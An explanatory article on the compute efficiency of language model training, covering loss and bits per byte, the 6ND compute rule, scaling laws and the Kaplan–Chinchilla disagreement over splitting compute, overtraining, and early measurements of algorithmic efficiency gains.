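# The compute efficiency of learning in AI models

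## Loss, training compute and compute multipliers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds text to the network, compares its prediction at each point with what comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true continuation more probable. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of general text, which is called pretraining, and then turn it into an assistant through further stages of training. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A single addition or multiplication is one FLOP.

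Models improve with more training compute, and the improvement is regular enough to forecast. But two developers who use the same amount of compute can end up with very different models if one has a better network design, cleaner data or a better method of adjusting the parameters. Compute efficiency is how good a model a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Measuring it requires a score for the model, a count of the training operations, and a curve that relates the two.

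### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and it is scored on the probability it gave the token that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 2% after "I", "like" 25% after "I really", and "chocolate" 5% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms are 3.91, 1.39 and 3.00, and their average is 2.77. This average is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. It is measured in nats, and a lower loss is better.

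Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.77 gives a perplexity of e^2.77, or about 16, which means that on average the model did as well as a random guess among 16 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity, which OpenAI plotted in a chart published in November 2026, is therefore the same as the loss.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that, with logarithms to base 2, each token's contribution is also the minimum number of bits needed to store that token so that anyone with the same model can recover it. Existing coding methods come within a couple of bits of the minimum for a whole text, even a long one. Our three predicted words, with their spaces, take up 22 bytes, or 176 bits, as ordinary text, but only about 12 bits with the model. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a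 compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

Averaging over tokens has a drawback. Let a different tokenizer cut "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and let the model give the second piece a probability of 100% once the first has appeared. The total for the three words stays the same, but it now spreads over four tokens, so the loss drops from 2.77 to 2.07 although the model predicts no better than before. Bits per byte removes most of this distortion, because the number of bytes in a text does not depend on the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

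bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × loss ÷ ln 2

Both tokenizers now score 0.54. The correction can be large in practice. *Parameter Golf* (2026), which covers a contest in building very small language models, compares two tokenizers that average about 2.4 and 3.7 bytes per token. The contest's baseline score of 1.2244 bits per byte equals a loss of 2.04 nats per token with the first and 3.14 with the second.

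*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) argues that bits per byte still depends on the tokenizer, which affects how many tokens each byte produces and how many bits the model spends on each token. Many papers call the measure independent of the tokenizer, and *Tokenizer Myths* lists several of them. Bits per byte makes comparisons between models with different tokenizers fairer, but a small difference may not mean much.

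The choice of test text matters at least as much. Developers measure loss on text held out of the training data, so that memorization cannot improve the score. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, discuss one such measurement, in which OpenAI scored 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. A model's loss on that sample is not comparable to another model's loss on web pages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the same objection to comparisons between companies and thinks the trend across one company's models over time is more informative.

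Loss also covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write working code. A low loss is a good foundation, but it does not show how many tasks the finished model will complete. Raschka nonetheless finds it fascinating how well the two correlate.

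### Six operations per parameter per token

The count of operations is simpler than one might expect. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked it out for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. To process one token, the network multiplies almost every parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N for a model with N parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and this costs about twice as much again, 4N. The total is 6N for each token, and for a training run of D tokens:

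C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, because each token requires 20 billion operations in the forward pass and 40 billion in the backward pass. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in a little under a year. A thousand such chips would take about eight hours if they lost no time communicating with each other.

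The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which the network relates a token to earlier ones. That compute grows with the length of the text being processed. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention adds a fraction equal to the text length divided by 12 times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token). For a width of 5,000 and their 1,024-token texts, the addition is under 2%. At 60,000 tokens, it would double the compute. Some newer designs send each token through only part of the network, in which case N should count only the parameters used for each token.

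### What a small exponent means

Plot loss against compute for a series of models, each of a sensible size for its budget, and the points fall on a smooth curve. Researchers usually describe it with a power law plus a constant:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here E is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute would remove. The remainder, L − E, is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its height, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it falls. Under plausible assumptions, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets E as an estimate of the data's entropy, or inherent unpredictability, and the reducible loss as an approximation of the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. For example, many words can follow "I really like", and no amount of training would let a model always predict which one a given writer chose.

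*Effective Frontiers* (2026) proposes that loss follows a power law because the frequencies of learnable patterns in text also follow one. Text contains a huge number of these patterns, a few very common and most rare. In this account, a model learns progressively rarer patterns as it grows, and each one reduces loss by less because it occurs less often.

The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues found about 0.050 for compute. Their formula had no irreducible term, although they noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.093 for small transformers after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, and cites 0.154 from a 2022 study that used a different tokenizer and different data. At an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈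 0.89), and three times the compute cuts it by about 5%.

| Scaling exponent | Cut in reducible loss from 3× compute | Cut from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 5% | 11% | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.093 | 10% | 19% | about 1,700× |
| 0.154 | 16% | 30% | about 90× |

The change looks even smaller in the total loss. If a model has a loss of 2.5, of which 1.9 is irreducible, an 11% cut in the rest lowers the total to about 2.43. This drop is barely visible on a chart, yet it took ten times the compute. A small improvement in loss can therefore be equivalent to a very large increase in compute.

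The compute equivalent of a drop in loss depends on E, which nobody can observe directly. Gundlach and colleagues list published fits from 1.68 to 2.01. Some of that spread reflects real differences in how predictable the texts are, but two teams that fitted the same data got 1.69 and 1.8. If a model's loss falls from 2.5 to 2.4 and the exponent is 0.093, the improvement is equivalent to using about 4 times the compute when E is 1.7 and about 11 times when E is 2.0. Comparisons between two training methods on the same text are more robust because the same E applies to both. When Gundlach and colleagues varied E in their own comparison, their estimates of the efficiency gain changed much less than when they varied the exponents.

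### Compute multipliers and effective compute

A recipe is everything that defines a training method apart from its scale: the architecture, data, settings, and optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters). Two recipes can be compared by how much compute each needs to reach the same target loss. The essay *Compute Multipliers* likens a discovery that makes training 20% more efficient at every scale to having 20% more chips. The discovery is slightly better, because chips have to exchange data, so a cluster that is 20% larger might run only 18% faster.

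Gundlach and colleagues define the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). The new recipe reaches the same loss with compute C/f(C) as the old recipe does with compute C. If f(C) is 3 at 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, the new recipe needs 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to match the loss of our example run. Papers often call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain. It is undefined where the old recipe's loss levels off before reaching the target.

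We write f(C) instead of a single number because the effect of an improvement may depend on scale. On a plot of reducible loss against compute, with logarithmic scales on both axes, each recipe is a straight line that slopes down to the right. An improvement can change this line in one of two ways.

In one case, the line shifts to the left and keeps its slope. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines is the same everywhere, so the multiplier is constant, and a value measured on a tiny model also holds for a huge one. The switch from SGD, an older optimizer, to the now standard AdamW seems to be an example. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.67-fold saving in compute on a small transformer, and found little difference in slope when they trained models of various sizes with each optimizer.

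In the other picture the new line is steeper. The gap widens to the right, and the multiplier grows with scale. The same team compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and got exponents of 0.093 and 0.067. At a reducible loss of 3.4 the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer; at 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. (Multiplying the gains they had measured for each component separately would have predicted 21.7 at the first of those points, so a recipe's multiplier is best measured on the whole recipe.) For two power laws with the same irreducible loss, the general result is:

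f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and f is constant. With the LSTM and transformer values, the power is about 0.28, so the multiplier nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so any figure for a modern training run is a long extrapolation.

Small experiments can be misleading when a new method has a steeper line, because that line can start out above the old one and cross it later. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse in small tests but would do better at scale. A multiplier can also vary without a change of exponent. For example, a developer who divides a budget badly between model size and data may lose little on a small run and much more on a large one.

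Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference recipe. Analysts use it to express progress in software and hardware in the same unit. If our example run uses a recipe with a constant threefold multiplier, its 1.2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute equal 3.6 × 10²² FLOP of effective compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that a given level of capability needs around six times less training compute each year.

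If the compute multiplier is constant, the choice of reference changes only the units, but if the curves have different slopes, it also changes the growth rate. For example, if a developer keeps the same transformer recipe and trains with ten times the compute, effective compute grows tenfold in transformer units but about 24-fold in LSTM units, using the exponents above. Measured in LSTM units, the developer seems to have made algorithmic progress, even though only the amount of training compute changed.

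### Savings of other kinds

A training run can also get cheaper without any gain in compute efficiency. Better chips lower the price of each operation, and better utilization means the chips spend less time idle, waiting for data. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, a way to carry out the attention step that saves time and energy but doesn't change the number of operations. All of these reduce the cost of training, but the curve of loss against training compute moves only when the number of operations needed to reach a given loss changes.

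Data efficiency, or how much a model learns from each token, is easier to confuse with compute efficiency. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach the same loss with fewer tokens. But each of those tokens costs more to process. The table shows three models that would all reach a loss of about 2.13, according to a fitted law that Gundlach and colleagues reproduce:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Operations per token when answering |
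|---|---|---|---|
| 39 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 79 billion |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 20 billion |
| 2.5 billion | 910 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 5 billion |

The largest model needs half as much data as the middle one but twice the training compute. A developer who was running out of text might accept that trade. The smallest needs far more text and slightly more training compute than the middle one, but it uses a quarter of the compute to answer, because using a model takes only the forward pass of 2N operations per token. For a service with many users, that saving can easily exceed the extra training compute. Reasoning models instead use more operations on each answer to improve it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to such models was worth about a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, but with substantially more compute per answer.

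## Scaling laws and how to split a compute budget, 2017 to 2024

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. To choose well, the developer needs a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, model size or the amount of data. The standard advice changed sharply between 2020 and 2022, and researchers didn't work out why the earlier advice had been so different until 2024.

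### Power laws in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, ran an early, broad test of whether error is predictable. They split large training sets into pieces, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model for each piece. They did this for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time in total. In all four fields, error fell as a power law in the amount of data.

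Most existing theory gave exponents of 0.5 or 1. The measured exponents were much smaller, at about 0.31 for images, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.0656 for models that predict the next word. With an exponent of 0.0656, ten times as much text lowers the loss by 14%, and halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much text.

Better designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, despite their quite different structures, had almost exactly the same exponent in word-level language modeling. If this held in general, developers could compare designs on small datasets and expect the same ranking on large ones. Hestness and colleagues recommended doing so, but warned that the small dataset must be large enough for the models to perform better than chance, and they had no method for choosing such a dataset. Both of their word-level designs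 were also recurrent, and when Gundlach and colleagues later compared LSTMs with transformers, they found different slopes.

### The case for larger models

Kaplan and colleagues studied transformers over a much wider range, with models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected loss only slightly, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same.

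Loss depended strongly on scale, with different exponents for model size, data and compute. With plenty of data, loss fell with the number of parameters N as N^(−0.076), so doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5%. With a large model and limited data, it fell with dataset size D as D^(−0.095). When the compute budget C was allocated well, it fell as C^(−0.050).

The team looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data grew as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as much text. Over a billionfold increase in compute, the model would grow almost four million times larger while the data grew about 270-fold. Most of the extra data would go into larger batches (the text a model processes between two adjustments of its parameters),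 so the number of adjustments would less than double.

This advice also meant stopping training early. Researchers usually trained a model until its loss had nearly stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that it was better to stop when the loss was still about 10% above the level where it would eventually settle. A developer who stopped there instead of at 2% would use 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

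"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" pointed out that its own laws could not all hold forever. Its data law had the lowest loss achievable with a dataset of size D falling as D^(−0.095). If data grows with compute C as C^0.27, that loss falls only as about C^(−0.03), because 0.095 × 0.27 ≈ 0.03. The compute law had loss falling faster, as C^(−0.050), so at some point it would predict a lower loss than the available data could support. The paper put the crossing near 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten or more. One guess in the paper was that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in text. The paper also listed more ordinary caveats, including that the laws had no theory behind them and that some important setting might not have been tuned properly.

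### Chinchilla

Developers built larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher with 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion. All three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind argued that these models were far too big for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data.

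One method followed whole training runs. The team trained each model size for four different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another method fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and varied the model size within each. A model that is too small or too large for its budget has a higher loss, so each budget gives a U-shaped curve. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. Finally, they fitted one formula to all the results:

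L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on only D tokens.

The optimal model size grew as C^0.50 with the training-run method, C^0.49 with the fixed budgets and C^0.46 with the formula. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow roughly equally, each about tripling when compute grows tenfold. Equal growth also removes most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found. If data grows as C^0.50, the lowest loss possible with that data falls as about C^(−0.048), nearly as fast as in their compute law.

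The team's estimates of the best model size for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. To test the prediction, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of test texts. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On the 62 tasks of BIG-bench, a broader benchmark, it averaged 65.1% compared with Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four.

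The comparison was persuasive, but it did not isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same data. Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the text-prediction results because a model that trains on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material. They also had only two comparable runs at this scale. And the optimal model size seemed to grow more slowly than a power law at high compute, in which case even their advice would make the largest models somewhat too big.

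### Deriving the optimal split

The formula turns the choice of N and D into a short calculus problem. We want the lowest L(N, D) for a budget of C = 6ND. The budget fixes D once we have chosen N, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula gives:

L(N) = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the middle term. It also raises the last term, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. At the minimum the two effects cancel, so the derivative is zero:

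−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and writing D for C/(6N) again gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, 1% more parameters would now lower the loss by exactly as much as 1% fewer tokens would raise it. Replacing D with C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives Hoffmann and colleagues' result:

N* = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The split doesn't depend directly on the irreducible loss E. If α and β are equal, both N and D grow as the square root of compute. If β is larger, adding data reduces the loss quickly, so the extra compute should go mainly to parameters.

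This worked example assumes a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP and uses the constants that *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated from the original experiments: A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478, β = 0.3658 and E = 1.8172.

1. αA is 167.6 and βB is 762.9, so their ratio is 0.2198.
2. α + β is 0.7136. Raising 0.2198 to the power 1/0.7136 gives G ≈ 0.1196.
3. C/6 is 1.667 × 10²³. The exponent for N is 0.3658/0.7136 ≈ 0.5126, and 1.667 × 10²³ raised to that power is about 8.01 × 10¹¹.
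4. N* is therefore 0.1196 × 8.01 × 10¹¹, or about 96 billion parameters.
5. D* is 1.667 × 10²³ divided by 96 billion, or about 1.74 trillion tokens.

That is 18 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio of about 20 that Besiroglu and colleagues report for their fit. The predicted loss is 1.96, of which 0.073 comes from the limited model size and 0.069 from the limited data. For Gopher's budget, the same constants give 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, almost the same as Chinchilla's model size and training data. Under the 2020 formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP would have gone to a model with about 1.2 trillion parameters, trained on only 140 billion tokens.

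### An error in the Chinchilla fit

The constants needed re-estimating because the published values conflicted with the rest of the Chinchilla paper. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio at which Chinchilla itself was trained. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a figure in the paper by reading the position and color of each dot, then refitted the formula.

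"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" identified two mistakes in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. The more serious mistake was in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. The DeepMind team confirmed this.

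The early stopping also explains why the paper's confidence interval for the exponent on model size was so narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. That precision would have required around 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the exponent at 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, which is consistent with the other two methods.

With the original constants, unrounded, a developer with a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP would train a model with 52 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion tokens. If the corrected law is right, this model is little more than half the optimal size, but training it wastes only about an eighth of the compute. Loss changes slowly near the optimum, so a moderate error in the split wastes little compute. This also makes the exact optimum hard to measure, since models of quite different sizes have almost the same loss.

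Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, examined another weak point, the paper's parameter counts. These differ from the counts that a standard formula gives for the same networks, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. The best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts one uses. The team also distorted the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but did not make it vary with compute. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters did make it vary with compute, because a fixed number is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

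### Why the two teams disagreed

An error of this last kind partly explains the 2020 result. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they can be half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the optimal size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

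Pearce and Song (2024) measured this effect in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They restated the Chinchilla formula without embeddings and simulated training runs for models in the 2020 size range. The exponent for model size was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the re-estimated ones, close to the 0.73 from 2020. They then trained five tiny models and analyzed the same runs twice, getting an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

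In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked on a larger scale, with more than 900 training runs and models of up to 901 million parameters. They reproduced the 2020 setup, then corrected it one step at a time. The table shows their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

| Training setup | Exponent for optimal model size |
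|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.497 |

The final layer turns the network's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Like the embeddings, it makes up a large share of a small model, but the 2020 team did not count its compute.

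Warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, rises gradually. The 2020 team used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. For small compute budgets, this was longer than the optimal length of the whole training run. Small models therefore had to train for longer than they otherwise should have, which made the optimal amount of data seem to grow slowly as the budget increased.

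A fixed batch of about half a million tokens gave the small models only a few hundred weight updates per run. For their last correction, Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with an optimizer setting that matters more when batches are small. The exponent fell to almost exactly 0.5.

Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed a different explanation. In most training runs the learning rate falls after the warmup, and they thought the disagreement arose because the 2020 team had not matched this decay to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that matching it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and their final setup reached 0.50 with no decay. Decay lowers the loss considerably but has little effect on the best split. Pearce and Song reached the same conclusion with their tiny models.

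The two explanations overlap, but Porian and colleagues' is more complete and rests on experiments with about a thousand times as much compute. The 2020 team had measured an exponent of 0.88 and reduced it to 0.73 with a correction for batch size. Counting embeddings explains the 0.73, but explaining the 0.88 also requires the warmup problem, which Pearce and Song did not identify. Both studies support the Chinchilla split.

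The mistakes of 2020 barely showed in the curve of loss against compute. Poor settings raised the loss of the small models by up to half a nat, but leaving the final layer out of the compute count made those models appear to use less compute than they did. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the two errors nearly cancelled out and the flawed setup gave almost the same curve as the corrected one, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that an experiment is sound.

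The slope of that line is less certain than the split. The formula implies that, if the developer always splits the budget well, reducible loss falls as compute grows, with an exponent of αβ/(α+β). This exponent is 0.178 with the re-estimated constants and 0.154 with the paper's rounded ones. Porian and colleagues got about 0.1 on their own data. Halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute at an exponent of 0.178 and about 1,000 times at 0.1. The 2020 exponent was far lower, and Pearce and Song attribute much of the difference to the 2020 analysis leaving out an irreducible loss term, not counting embeddings, and using small models.

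### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers can usually afford only one full-scale run, so they train many small models, fit a law to their losses and extrapolate it to the full budget. The largest of DeepMind's nine fixed compute budgets was about 1/190 of Chinchilla's. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading labs rely almost entirely on a simpler version of this method. These labs keep the ratio of tokens to parameters constant, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek has done, and fit a single curve of loss against compute.

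The small runs used to fit a scaling law have to be well tuned. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant to their best losses in each setup. The curve from the tuned setup extrapolated well. A new model with 901 million parameters, trained with about three times the largest earlier compute budget, reached a loss of 2.943, in line with the trend. The curves from the other setups extrapolated poorly. Tuning matters most for small models, so a law fitted to poorly tuned small models mixes the effect of scale with the effect of bad settings, which fades as models grow.

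Fitting can introduce errors even when the data are perfect. The U-shaped curve for a fixed budget is not a parabola unless α and β are equal, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola lies slightly off the true optimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, generated noise-free losses from the published Chinchilla formula and applied DeepMind's fixed-budget method to them. The resulting law had an error of 0.3% when the model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum. The exponent was still correct, because the fitted minimum is off by the same factor at every budget.

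Real experiments have larger errors because the model sizes are rarely centered on the optimum. Czech and colleagues read the data points off a chart that Meta had published for Llama 3, an openly available model with 405 billion parameters and a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parabolas overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with fitting the whole formula at once. A developer who followed them would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. Removing the badly centered budgets eliminated almost all of the difference. The finding matters because Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and DeepSeek have all used the method, but the loss is small compared with the mistake that Chinchilla corrected.

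### Revisions to the formula

A deeper problem is that the Chinchilla formula adds the penalties for size and data as if they were independent. If they were, extra text would lower the loss of a small model and a large model by the same amount. Videau and colleagues found that this is not quite true: a large model gains more from extra text. Their alternative has one additional exponent, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

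With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. Other values of k link the effects of size and data, much as Kaplan and colleagues' formula had done in 2020. The best split is derived the same way, since whatever minimizes the sum in brackets also minimizes a power of it. But the fitted constants change, so the recommended split does too. Videau and colleagues report that the two formulas' ratios of tokens to parameters differ 100-fold at the largest budgets, and that the new formula is closer to the measured optimum.

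They tested both formulas on runs larger than any used in the fit. On their own set, which held out three runs of about 10²² FLOP, the new formula reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a larger public set it reduced the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%, although it did clearly better there when only the model size or only the amount of data went beyond the fitted range. Errors of a few percent are substantial. At a loss of 2, an error of 5% is 0.1 nats, while the formula with the re-estimated constants predicts a total difference of less than 0.03 nats between Gopher and Chinchilla.

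Other recent work also shows that the recommended split can depend heavily on the formula and its constants. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a law with separate terms for the number of training steps and the batch size. The law and a direct Chinchilla fit give similar optimal model sizes only over a fairly narrow range of compute, and the paper advises against using the new law to split compute between model size and data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) looks at cases where text is scarce and developers have to repeat it. After refitting the constants to the experiments in question, it found that changing them can even reverse the advice.

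The optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters can also differ from 20. Porian and colleagues describe one team that found a much higher ratio optimal for its models. They also note that DeepSeek's researchers got a different exponent on one dataset and attributed the difference to the data's higher quality. Porian and colleagues got an exponent close to Chinchilla's on the same dataset, and suspect that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text. There is good evidence for growing model size and data at roughly equal rates, but each developer has to measure the exact ratio for its own recipe.

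### Training past the optimum

Many developers knowingly exceed the compute-optimal ratio. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the compute used to answer users, which is 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Training a smaller model on more text to reduce that compute is called overtraining.

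The table shows this trade-off for the example of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each model in it would reach a loss of 1.96 according to the re-estimated formula. The last column shows how many tokens a model must process for users before its total compute, including training, drops below that of the 96-billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens in use to break even |
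|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | – |
| 48 billion | 4.4 trillion | 91 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 trillion |
| 32 billion | 10.9 trillion | 340 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 trillion |
| 24 billion | 31 trillion | 1,300 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 24 trillion |

Halving the model's size is a good trade, because it takes only 26% more training compute and halves the compute needed for each answer. The extra training compute rises steeply as the model shrinks further. Below about 14 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the penalty for size alone would exceed the whole reducible loss. The lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones, because Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula is accurate for balanced models but off by several percent at the extremes, including very small models trained on very large amounts of data.

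Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most 20% more training compute. Overtraining has since become normal for small and medium-sized models, and Porian and colleagues cite Meta's early Llama models and Mistral 7B as examples. But Czech and colleagues write that developers still often train the largest models near the compute-optimal point. Llama 3's budget and size imply about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter, which is only about twice the Chinchilla ratio.

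Overtraining complicates measuring efficiency from finished models. The 48-billion-parameter model in the table uses more training compute than the 96-billion one to reach the same loss, so its developer looks 21% less efficient by that measure. But both models come from the same recipe, and after a few trillion tokens of use, the smaller one has used less compute in total, counting both training and inference.

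## Counting efficiency as extra compute, 2019 to 2026

A scaling law describes one training recipe, but recipes keep improving. To measure how fast, researchers usually pick a level of performance, compare the training compute needed to reach it in different years, and convert the drop into an annual rate. Central estimates range from less than twofold to almost 60-fold a year, partly because of noise and partly because the researchers measured different things.

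### Matching AlexNet with 44 times less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI trained later networks from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs and set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time.

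EfficientNet, published in 2019, reached the target with 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the images, and each pass took half as many operations. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took 2.6 times as many operations, so it used only 4.3 times less compute. Overall, efficiency doubled every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold growth a year. Moore's law in its original form, a doubling every two years, would have improved chips 11-fold over the same period.

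The figure of 44 depends on small choices. AlexNet's full training took 90 passes over the data, but it had already reached 78.8% after 62. If training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient, with no meaningful change in their final accuracy. Progress was much faster on some other tasks. In machine translation, the transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute.

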